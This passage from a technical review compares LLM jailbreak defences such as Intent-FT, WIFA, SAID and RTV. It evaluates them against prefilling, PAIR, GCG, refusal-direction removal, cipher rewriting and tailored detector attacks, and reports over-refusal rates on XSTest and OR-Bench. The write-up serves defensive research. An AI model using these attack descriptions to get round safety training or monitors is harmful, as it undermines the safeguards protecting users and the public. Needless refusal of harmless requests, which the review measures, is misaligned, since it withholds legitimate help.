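Further training on ordinary refusals gave little protection against these attacks. On Llama, PAIR still succeeded 98% of the time and prefilling 23%. But that training used plain harmful requests, while Intent-FT used disguised ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of stating the intent from that of training on disguised requests.

Prompting a model to state the intent can help even without training, depending on the model. Intention Analysis, an earlier method that does this, cut the success rate on Llama to 32% for PAIR and 10% for prefilling, but on Qwen the rates were still 89% and 36%. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the harmless examples, it learned to state intents but remained highly vulnerable. Adding 60 harmful examples was enough for a robust defence. Learning to state intents is therefore not enough, and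 the model also has to practise finding a harmful intent and refusing because of it.

### Control over the opening tag

The prefilling result depends on who controls the start of the answer. In the test, the compliant text came at the end of the request, and Intent-FT adds its tag at the end of the instruction. The tag gives the model a new point at which to consider the request, much like the inserted assistant header in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Someone running an open-weight model can omit the tag or write the whole statement of intent for the model. Yeo and colleagues tested neither case, so the 3% applies only where the deployer controls the tag.

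A provider could keep that control and still offer prefilling by having the model write the statement of intent first, where the customer can't change it, and inserting the customer's text after the closing tag. The model would then have to refuse after both a statement of harmful intent and a compliant opening, which is harder than the test it passed.

Intent-FT's resistance to harmful fine-tuning also assumes that the provider controls the fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, both Intent-FT models had an ASR of 0%, compared with 71% for the original Llama and 70% for the original Qwen. However, the researchers had mixed ten safety examples into the attacker's data, which only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can do. For Intent-FT, these examples included statements of intent. The other defences also got ten safety examples, so the comparison between defences is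 reasonable.

Yeo and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the hidden states. This worked much less well on Intent-FT models than on the originals, and they concluded that the training weakens the direction. A simpler explanation is that they computed the direction at the wrong position. They used the states that determine the start of the answer. At that point an ordinary model is about to refuse or comply, but an Intent-FT model is about to describe the request in either case. Its decision to refuse comes after the closing tag, so a weak signal at the start doesn't show that refusal has become harder to remove. Stronger steering still jailbroke the models on a significant proportion of requests, although it also made them less accurate. Llama's score on questions about hazardous biology fell from 70.3% to 60.7%.

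### Over-refusal

On XSTest, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer harmless prompts after Intent-FT than before it. Yeo and colleagues do not claim this for Qwen. Further refusal training raised over-refusal substantially, and so did Intention Analysis, whose prompts repeatedly remind the model about safety. When asked how to "smash" an exam, the Intent-FT model interpreted the question as being about doing well, while a model prompted to analyse the intent flagged possible cheating.

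The training design probably helps the model avoid refusing harmless requests. The statements of intent for these requests don't label them as safe, because a model trained to write such labels would sometimes mislabel a harmless request and refuse it. However, Yeo and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests this method gave very different results from a classifier. Losses in general ability were mostly small, and the largest was 4.8 points, for Llama on a set of school science questions.

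All the disguised requests in Intent-FT's training data are harmful, so the model could learn to treat role play or a fictional setting as a reason to refuse. XSTest doesn't cover this likely source of over-refusal. A model trained with TSC-GRPO could similarly learn to refuse anything followed by an optimised suffix.

### WIFA: the same wrappers on harmless requests

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, designed their training data to prevent this shortcut. Their method, WIFA, puts both harmful and harmless requests in each of seven kinds of wrapper, including academic research, fiction, hypothetical questions and unrestricted personas. For example, a novelist's character might need to explain how to write fake news or how to reduce air pollution. Because the wrapper is the same in both cases, the model has to rely on the request inside.

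The training data come from 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. All versions of a request form an intent group and share the same target answer, which begins by restating the plain request between two markers. The rest of the answer is the model's own response to that plain request, so WIFA needs no teacher model. Each harmful group also contains two unwrapped versions with ordinary refusals. The full dataset has 5,750 examples.

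Fine-tuning directly on these examples made the models refuse too much, so Wu and colleagues developed two further methods. WIFA-Boost adds a second stage of training with the same harmful examples and unwrapped harmless requests. A-GCRT uses the intent groups more directly. For each version $x$ of a request, it measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing at the first token after the restated request:

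$$s(x)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ell(r)-\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ell(c)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token, $\mathcal R$ contains tokens that typically begin a refusal, and $\mathcal C$ contains tokens that typically begin an answer. For three versions of one request, with a mean score of $\bar s$, A-GCRT adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

$$\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(s_i-\bar s)^2+\gamma\max(0,\,m\mp\bar s)$$

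The sign is minus for harmful requests and plus for harmless ones. Suppose $m=5$, $\gamma=1$, and a harmful request scores 6, 4 and −1 in three wrappers. The mean is 3, the variance term is about 8.7 and the anchor term is 2. Training pulls the three scores together and pushes their mean up towards 5. For a harmless request, it would push the mean down towards −5.

The variance term resembles the alignment loss of the causal intent probe, since both penalise differences between versions of one request. But A-GCRT applies the variance term to the model's decision to refuse, while the probe's loss only shapes the output of a separate network. The anchor term also uses harm labels, which the probe's training does not.

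### What WIFA achieved

The main safety measure is the refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over five ways of rewriting them. OR-Bench and XSTest measure over-refusal. Each cell shows the result for Qwen2.5-7B first and Llama-3.1-8B second.

| Training | Rewritten harmful requests refused | OR-Bench refusals | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% / 30.5% | 25.7% / 30.9% | 10.7% / 14.4% |
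| WIFA examples only | 63.6% / 41.8% | 69.7% / 67.4% | 20.0% / 33.3% |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7% / 46.8% | 56.0% / 64.3% | 20.9% / 16.7% |
| A-GCRT | 46.7% / 42.2% | 17.4% / 38.9% | 16.3% / 12.9% |

A-GCRT made Qwen refuse more harmful requests, but its effect on over-refusal depends on the test, because refusals fell on OR-Bench and rose on XSTest. The result looks like the best compromise when over-refusal is measured on OR-Bench.

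The safety gain on Qwen is also less solid than it looks, because it depends heavily on which model judges the responses. With the main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the average gain from A-GCRT over all five rewritings was 24.6 points. Of these, 17.4 came from requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 10.2% to 97.3%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the original model already refused 97.7% of them, leaving almost no room for improvement, and the average gain was 11.2 points.

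Without the cipher, the main judge's average for Qwen rises from 25% to 34% with A-GCRT and to 57% with WIFA-Boost. WIFA-Boost's improvement is therefore more convincing, but it comes with a lot of over-refusal.

Wu and colleagues also tested 15 attacks that weren't in the training data. The average ASR across Qwen, Llama and Mistral-7B fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and 12.4% with A-GCRT. Several of these attacks use an unrestricted persona, as two of the training wrappers do, so they are not entirely new. On Qwen, A-GCRT did less well against attacks that are less like the wrappers. PAIR still succeeded 26.5% of the time and AutoDAN 40.5%. When the researchers ran GCG separately against each trained model, its average ASR fell from 47.1% to 8.9% with WIFA-Boost and 21.8% with A-GCRT. They didn't test prefilling.

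### Whether shared wrappers are what helps

Wu and colleagues varied the training data for Qwen to find out which parts mattered. In this table, "harmful refused" is again the average over the five rewritings.

| Harmless requests in training | Intent stated first | Harmful refused | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Plain | No | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Wrapped | No | 43.6% | 76.0% |
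| Plain | Yes | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Wrapped | Yes | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Restating the request and wrapping the harmless examples worked much better together than either did alone. The most informative comparison is between the two versions with wrapped examples, because they contain the same number of examples. It suggests that stating the intent provides a benefit beyond that of exposure to disguises, which the Intent-FT experiments couldn't establish.

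The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Raising the number of harmless examples from 3,500 to 4,500 lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 63.6% to 48.0%, a change nearly as large as the effects in the table. Wu and colleagues used a single training seed, so they can't show how much the results vary by chance.

A more serious gap is that neither over-refusal test checks whether the shared wrappers serve their purpose, which is to stop the model from refusing harmless requests that involve fiction or role play. OR-Bench and XSTest contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but without such wrappers, and the wrapped examples increased refusals on OR-Bench. A direct test would wrap new harmless requests and count how many the model refuses.

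WIFA also defines intent narrowly. Every wrapped prompt contains the original request almost word for word, so the model can produce the restatement by copying. The causal intent probe has the same limitation. It is harder to find an intent that the prompt never states directly, as Intent-FT's teacher did for WildJailbreak prompts.

### Rewarding an accurate description

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate statements of intent, while reinforcement learning can reward it for writing accurate ones. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tried this with a safety classifier, a model that labels requests as harmful or harmless but doesn't answer them.

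The AIMS dataset contains 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts. A classifier trained on part of WildGuardMix was used to select prompts from the rest that it found hard to classify, with an estimated 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. People then described the intent of each prompt in one sentence and judged whether the prompt was harmful. They also found the task hard, and their labels matched WildGuardMix's for only 72% of prompts.

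The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, each containing some reasoning, a statement of intent and a label. The reward was

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{label}}\times R_{\text{length}}\times R_{\text{intent}}$$

For $R_{\text{intent}}$, another language model compared the stated intent with the human description. TSC-GRPO adds the parts of its reward, but here they are multiplied, so a response with the wrong label gets no reward, however well it describes the intent.

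This reward also avoids TSC-GRPO's problem that a request's intent is the same for every answer in a group. The model's descriptions of that intent differ in accuracy, so GRPO can compare them.

Ferrao and colleagues compared the full reward with one that checked only the format and the label; the model had to state the intent in both cases. The average F1 score over five benchmarks rose from 0.818 to 0.836 with the full reward, though the 95% confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The improvement came mainly from XSTest (0.904 to 0.958) and ToxicChat, a set of real conversations (0.685 to 0.743). On WildGuardTest, which contains jailbreak prompts, the score fell from 0.871 to 0.863. Rewarding accurate descriptions of intent therefore seems to help with ordinary requests that sound harmful, but there is no sign that it helps with disguised attacks.

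The reward is also only as reliable as the model that judges the descriptions. On a sample of 100, that model agreed with a human expert 74% of the time, while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time.

### Extracting the intent in a separate step

A separate system that reads only the user's prompt isn't exposed to prefilling, because prefilling affects the answer. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the Guardrail Advisor. This 7-billion-parameter Qwen model turns a disguised prompt into a plain statement of what the user wants, then passes the statement to other safety mechanisms.

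The Advisor also receives a causal graph of prompt features, though "causal" has a different meaning here than in the causal intent probe. To learn the graph, Pan and colleagues combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful questions and tried every combination on seven models, making 35,000 attempts. They labelled the prompts with 37 features, such as length, tone and the number of steps in the task. A neural network then learned a graph of 213 links between features and outcomes. In this graph, the number of steps and the amount of background information are among the direct causes of harmful answers.

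These data don't justify the word "causes". Most of the features describe the template, so the 35,000 attempts contain only about 100 independent combinations of them. If templates with many steps also tend to be long and full of background, it is hard to tell which feature matters. Pan and colleagues checked the graph by shuffling the data, which reduced the number of links from 213 to 78. This shows that the graph reflects real associations, but not that they are causal. Changing one feature at a time and testing the models again would give better evidence of causation.

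The evaluation uses BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases the Advisor's statement shares with a reference. These scores are a poor guide to safety because a single word can separate a harmful request from a harmless one, and a statement that got only that word wrong would still score well.

SAID, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, proposed, requires no training. The model that will answer the request first extracts its intents in a separate call, splitting long prompts into segments. SAID then puts a fixed safety reminder in front of each intent $s_i$ and sends it to the model as a new request. If the model refuses any of them, SAID rejects the original prompt:

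$$D=\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}\text{IsRefusal}\big(M(\pi^*\oplus s_i)\big)$$

$M$ is the model, $\pi^*$ is the reminder, and $D$ is 1 if the prompt is rejected. Chen and colleagues choose the reminder in advance by testing candidates on harmful and harmless prompts. They keep the one that makes the model refuse harmful prompts most often while still giving useful answers to enough of the harmless ones.

The rule catches a harmful intent hidden among harmless ones, but it also makes a needless refusal more likely. If each harmless intent had a 2% chance of refusal, independently of the others, a prompt with five intents would have a 9.6% chance. That prompt would also take up to seven calls to the model instead of one. If the extraction misses the harmful intent, SAID gives the model the original prompt, with the disguise intact and no further protection.

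Chen and colleagues report that SAID beat existing defences on four open models under six attacks. In their threat model, the attacker controls only the user's prompt and so cannot prefill the answer. If the service runs SAID's checks, SAID should still reject a plainly worded request with a prefilled answer, because those checks take place in separate calls.

### Whether the stated intent drives the decision

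A model could state a prompt's intent accurately but decide whether to refuse on other grounds. Yeo and colleagues have some evidence that the statement can affect the decision. They took PAIR prompts that had succeeded against the original models, added the intent statements that Intent-FT models had written for those prompts, and tested the original models again. The ASR fell substantially on Llama and almost to zero on GPT-4.1-mini, but less on Qwen. The original models had no training in using such statements, so the text itself must have made the difference. However, the statements often mention that the prompt is trying to get around safeguards, so a general warning might have worked as well. The researchers didn't test one.

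A model's statement of intent doesn't always determine its answer. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama model prompted to analyse a request described the request's intent as harmful and complied anyway. Ferrao and colleagues found something similar in their classifiers. Of 71 harmless ToxicChat prompts that the supervised model mislabelled and the GRPO model labelled correctly, six had closely matching statements of intent from both models. In those six cases, the supervised model had understood the request but still labelled it harmful.

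Ferrao and colleagues also had a model write several intents for one prompt, then choose a label for each. They used DPO to train the model away from intents that led to wrong labels. Their best version raised the average F1 score from 0.792 to 0.812, but the mean over ten versions was only 0.795. They don't report how often the label changed when only the intent did, which would have measured the intent's influence more directly.

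A simple test would be to swap the intent statements, pairing a harmful request with a statement that describes a harmless one, and the reverse. If the answer followed the request, the statement would have little effect, and the benefit of Intent-FT would have to come from the rest of its training. If the answer followed the statement, the statement would determine the model's decision, but anyone able to write it could then get a harmful answer by describing the request as harmless.

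So tying the answer closely to the stated intent is useful only when the deployer controls that statement. An open-weight model would be safer if it could also check the statement against the request and overrule it when it is false. RECAP's results suggest that training can teach something like this, since its models nearly always refused even when an attacker had written all of their reasoning.

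## How these defences fare against attackers who adapt

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) reported for these defences come from attacks that others had published before the defence existed. A determined attacker would study the defended model and keep changing the attack until it worked. The papers differ greatly in how much effort went into attacking their own defences this way.

### Three levels of test

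The weakest test uses a fixed set of attacks, usually chosen because they worked on undefended models. A search test runs an algorithm such as GCG or PAIR against the defended model, so each attempt can build on the model's response to the last one. In a tailored test, the attacker also knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make almost any change to a model look like a defence, because attacks tuned to the old weights may stop working after further training of any kind.

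The table places four of the defences on this scale.

| Defence | Search attacks | Attacks designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| TSC-GRPO | GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR; budgets unstated, and unstated whether the searches ran on the trained models | None reported |
| Intent-FT | PAIR and a suffix search on the trained models, with stated budgets | Partly: a search adjusted to answers that open with an intent statement, and stronger steering |
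| RECAP | GCG | Two, both using prepared text: misleading reasoning inserted up to three times, and a whole chain of thought supplied by the attacker |
| HARC | PAIR | None among the four jailbreaks tested |

Intent-FT has the best-documented search tests. Yeo and colleagues report that attacks on it needed more iterations than attacks on any other defence they compared, and still succeeded less often. TSC-GRPO was tested against the widest range of attacks, but there is the least information about how they were run, so its results may belong to the first level or the second.

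### Twelve published defences

The best evidence on attacks tailored to each defence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). For each of 12 defences, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to break it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

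Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which reword or repeat instructions in the prompt, had attack success rates (ASRs) as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks but above 95% under a search-based attack. The ASR for MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate classifier that screens the input, did better than three similar detectors, but its ASR still reached 71%.

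MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs a model twice and compares the actions it takes, which works only if the attacker doesn't anticipate the second run. A search with no explicit knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and an attack tailored to it with full knowledge of its paper and implementation raised that to 95%.

The result closest to TSC-GRPO and HARC concerns circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's hidden states when they begin to represent harmful content. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model with GRPO and reached an ASR of 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench. So a defence that acts on internal representations, rather than on the wording of prompts or answers, can still fail completely.

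These results don't transfer directly to every defence in this report. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and an optimised safety prompt called RPO, against jailbreaks. The others protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads on a user's behalf. None of the 12 trains a model specifically to abandon an answer it has already begun. The researchers also gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

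People did even better than the algorithms. In a competition with more than 500 participants, humans collectively broke every defence and scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Only one participant had to succeed for the group to get credit, but a publicly available model faces roughly the same situation.

### Training on attacks that don't change

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, which researchers spent years training to resist small malicious changes to a picture. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of such changes failed quickly once attackers adapted. Training gave meaningful robustness only when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier.

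The two approaches minimise different quantities. Let $L(\theta;q,a)$ be large when a model with parameters $\theta$ complies with a harmful request $q$ under attack $a$. Training on a fixed set $A_0$ reduces the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\in A_0}\big[L(\theta;q,a)\big]$$

Training with attacks inside the loop reduces the worst loss over a whole class of attacks $A$:

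$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{a\in A}L(\theta;q,a)\Big]$$

Suppose a model refuses after 99 of 100 possible openings and complies after the other one, with a loss of 0 for refusing and 1 for complying. The average loss is 0.01, so fixed training has almost nothing left to correct. But the worst loss is still 1, and an attacker needs only that one opening. Once training corrects it, a different opening may become the worst, so the search for the worst opening has to continue during training.

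TSC-GRPO falls between the two. The current model writes the continuations, but they always start from the openings, suffixes and partial answers that Zhou and colleagues prepared for the probe. The method doesn't search for openings that the partly trained model handles badly. By Nasr and colleagues' argument, the model should do well on similar openings and suffixes, but those results are weak evidence of what a new search would find.

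Lyu and colleagues trained on the harmful span in its most damaging position, a small example of searching for attacks during training. This did no better against prefilling than the simpler recovery training. That result is consistent with a qualification in the work on images, where the robustness applied to the kinds of attack used in training.

Running a full search inside the training loop would take a lot of compute. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG typically takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each to produce one 20-token suffix, which comes to 256,000 queries. Searching just once for each of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, the source of TSC-GRPO's harmful requests, would take about 84 million. Refreshing the openings would take much less compute, because the developer could keep a large pool of them, test each on the current model, and train on whichever came closest to producing a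 harmful answer. Leaving some kinds of opening out of the pool would show whether the protection extends to them.

### A hidden-state detector that failed and its replacement

TSC-GRPO uses its probe only during training, so someone attacking the finished model has no probe to evade. Errors in the probe matter only if they affected what the model learned. A detector that reads hidden states while the model is in use is more exposed, because an attacker who knows the detector can optimise against it directly.

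JBShield, a detector of this kind, computes one score for a "toxic" concept and another for a "jailbreak" concept, each from the hidden states at a single layer. It flags a prompt only when both scores pass their thresholds. Its developers ran their own adaptive tests and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) retested it on the same model with full knowledge of the detector.

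Derya and Sunar's percentages cover only the requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt. The last column below gives successes out of all 100 HarmBench requests.

| Attack on JBShield | Candidates found | ASR as reported | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that ignores the detector | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Tailored attack | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |
| Tailored attack after the most favourable recalibration | 92 | 64.1% | 59 |

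The middle row is the main result. Derya and Sunar obtained five figures by varying the number of example prompts used to set up the detector. The third row shows the highest, and the lowest was 43.6%. JBShield also has a component that steers the hidden states back towards refusal, which reduced the main result from 53.4% to 30.7%. The tailored attack needed an average of about 40 search steps out of the 600 allowed.

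Judged by the first row alone, JBShield would look strong, as it did in its developers' own adaptive tests. Derya and Sunar could not reproduce those tests because the developers hadn't described the attack in detail or published its code. A reported ASR of zero under an "adaptive" attack is hard to interpret without knowing how good the attack was.

Derya and Sunar blame the failure on JBShield's reliance on single layers and on its rule that both scores must be high, since defeating either score defeats the detector. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which RTV treats as a fingerprint $f$ of the prompt. It then measures how unusual the fingerprint is:

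$$d(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average fingerprint of a group of ordinary prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers vary and move together within that group. If the fingerprint were a single number with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading of 0.6 would be at a distance of 3. RTV computes a prompt's distance to ordinary harmless prompts and to ordinary harmful ones, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold.

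With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts generated to attack JBShield. With it set to flag 1%, RTV caught 133. RTV did worse than JBShield on some older attacks, catching 72% of AutoDAN prompts compared with 97%, and 58% of PAIR prompts compared with 77%. JBShield had an advantage on these because it learns from examples of each attack, while RTV uses none.

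Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks against RTV, again with full knowledge of it. The more successful one had an ASR of 7% and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They think the attacker's goals conflict, because a prompt has to suppress the refusal signal to get an answer but keep the signal looking normal to avoid detection.

This is encouraging, but the researchers were again testing their own defence. The search used most of its 600 steps on an average request, so the result is only weak evidence about an attacker who can run more steps. However, the few successes came relatively early, after 181 steps on average, which suggests that extra steps might not help much. All the tests used one model and attacks that add text to the prompt. Bailey and colleagues had earlier broken similar detectors by optimising the model's input vectors directly, and Derya and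 Sunar, who describe that work, leave open whether RTV would survive such an attack.

RTV also has a gap against adversarial prefixes. It deliberately lets plainly worded harmful prompts through, because their fingerprints look like those of other harmful prompts and the model can be relied on to refuse them. Prefilling prevents that refusal, so if RTV reads only the prompt, it should miss a plainly worded harmful request with a prefilled answer.

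### Prefilling across fifty models

The broadest study of prefilling is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI. It tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, using 23 generic strategies for writing the opening and five variants of each, so every request got 115 attempts. The main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, many about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attempt counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the answer strongly harmful.

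When an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked, the attack success rate was close to 100% for nearly all of the large recent models. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the main exception, at 75%. The best single strategy alone reached 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on several other models. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

Without prefilling, most of these models refused far more often over the same number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1, however, still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so its results show less about the effect of prefilling than those of models that were otherwise hard to break.

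The choice of opening mattered a great deal. Across six recent models, a plain agreeable phrase succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while the most effective strategy succeeded on 73.7%. Zhou and colleagues describe their prefilling test as forcing a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is" or part of an answer, but don't say how many variants they tried. If they relied mainly on the plain phrase, TSC-GRPO's perfect score was against one of the weakest openings available. The partial harmful answers in the training data are probably harder to resist, but they are only one kind of opening.

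The number of attempts matters as well. TSC-GRPO's prefilling result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6% per attempt. If each of 115 attempts at a request had that chance of success, independently of the others, the attacker would succeed about half the time:

$$1-(1-0.006)^{115}\approx0.50$$

Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the figure for equally strong openings would be lower. But a test with one attempt per request can't rule out a serious weakness to repeated attempts.

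### Generic and model-specific openings

Some reasoning models resisted the generic strategies well. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, all the generic strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. An opening written for this model raised that to 92.2%. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best generic strategy reached 32.4% and a model-specific one 54.8%, or 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short.

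Struppek and colleagues wrote the model-specific openings by observing how each model usually responds, without extensive prompt engineering. So the low success rate of generic openings on GPT-OSS mostly reflects an attacker who hadn't looked at the model. The same could be true of results for models trained with RECAP or TSC-GRPO, since neither method has been tested against openings written after someone studied the trained model.

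Bypassing GPT-OSS's reasoning worked on at least 99% of requests, but it made the model less capable. Almost every strategy lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points, though the model-specific opening lowered it by only 4.8 points. An attacker who wants help with something difficult therefore has a reason to keep the reasoning intact, so a defence that works only during the reasoning still has some value.

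Struppek and colleagues also counted harmful reasoning as a successful attack, even when the model refused in its final answer. This happened often with DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several other models, and the harmful text was usually well organised and detailed. RECAP's own evaluation covers only the final answer. Because the reasoning of RECAP-trained models often stays unsafe, RECAP could look considerably worse on Struppek and colleagues' measure.

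None of the 50 models had been trained with any of the defences compared here. The study shows how far ordinary safety training falls short against prefilling, and it provides a much harder test that has not yet been run on those defences.

### When the attacker has the weights

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out every safeguard outside the model, including filters, bans on prefilling and limits on the number of attempts, so the only defences left are those trained into its weights.

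An attacker who has the model's weights can search for a successful attack in private, with exact gradients and no limit on attempts. They can also write any part of the answer or the reasoning, steer the hidden states, or fine-tune the model. The developer can't see any of this or recall the copy once a weakness becomes known, so a released model has to resist attacks invented after its release.

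Defences trained into the weights have a mixed record against attackers who adapt. Fine-tuning easily undoes HARC. TSC-GRPO reportedly resists it much better, but that result is poorly documented. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler modified an attack from the original circuit-breaker evaluation in three ways and broke both released models on every request. The attack alters the vectors at the model's input, so it requires access to the weights.

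Yeo and colleagues state that Intent-FT's robustness doesn't extend to attackers with full access. Steering did make the Intent-FT version of Llama less accurate on hazardous biology questions, and so somewhat less useful to an attacker, whereas it slightly raised the original Llama's score, from 70.7% to 74.3%. But the Intent-FT version of Qwen fell only from 69.7% to 66.7%, so the attacker would still have a largely capable model.

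Better resistance to prefilling may also just lead attackers to use other methods. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three models with the refusal mechanism edited out of their weights. Without any prefilling, these versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% to 98.3% of the ClearHarm requests. People can already download models altered in this way. To substantially reduce the risk from an open-weight model, a defence would have to withstand editing and fine-tuning as well as prefilling.

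### Raising the cost and adding layers

A defence can be worth having even if some attackers can break it. Many people who try a jailbreak have little time or skill, and will give up if the well-known methods fail. Nasr and colleagues similarly call detectors useful, though limited, because they block unsophisticated attacks. However, they don't consider a defence secure just because it makes attacks harder, if a cluster of GPUs can still break it in a day.

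A search that takes 256,000 queries would be expensive and conspicuous on a model behind a paid interface. An attacker can avoid this by running the search on an open model and reusing the result, but such attacks are often much less effective on the target model. In tests in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), with 15 attempts per request, the most successful transferred attack had an ASR of 16% on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, both older models by now. Plain harmful requests succeeded 7% and 5% of the time.

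Luo and Han mainly asked whether several defences work better together. They compared 15 defences that a company can add without retraining the model, including classifiers that screen prompts (input guards), classifiers that screen answers (output guards) and safety reminders added to the prompt. They first ran 19 attacks on undefended models, then tested the defences against five of the most effective. The table shows the three combinations they recommend for different needs. Utility measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

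| Combination | Average reduction in ASR | Change in utility | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

The reductions are relative to the original ASR, so a 94.6% reduction would lower an 80% success rate to about 4%. The combinations did about as well on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they reduced ASR by 84.8% to 100%. However, the two larger combinations rejected 7% to 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the undefended models rejected none.

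Combining layers helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because they tend to miss the same attacks. Llama Guard alone reduced the ASR by 67.0%, and WildGuard, a similar output classifier, reduced it by 70.8%. If their misses were independent, about $0.33\times0.292\approx0.10$ of the attacks would get past both, for a reduction of roughly 90%. The measured reduction with both was 83.7%. Layers that check different things, such as the prompt, the hidden states and the finished answer, might have fewer misses in common.

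Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks by their success on undefended models may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Their figures therefore measure how well layered defences work against attackers who haven't adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past every detector they tried, even when several were combined, so the 97.4% would probably fall under a tailored attack, though nobody has measured by how much. Layers are still useful because an attacker has to get past all of them at once, and each failed attempt can alert the provider.

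The CASCADE tests also left out defences that require retraining, so they don't show how much TSC-GRPO or RECAP would add to a good set of guards. An output guard can stop a harmful answer however it began, so late-stage refusal is less important for a company that screens every answer. The trained refusal would matter most for the answers the guard misses, and a useful test would measure it on those answers.
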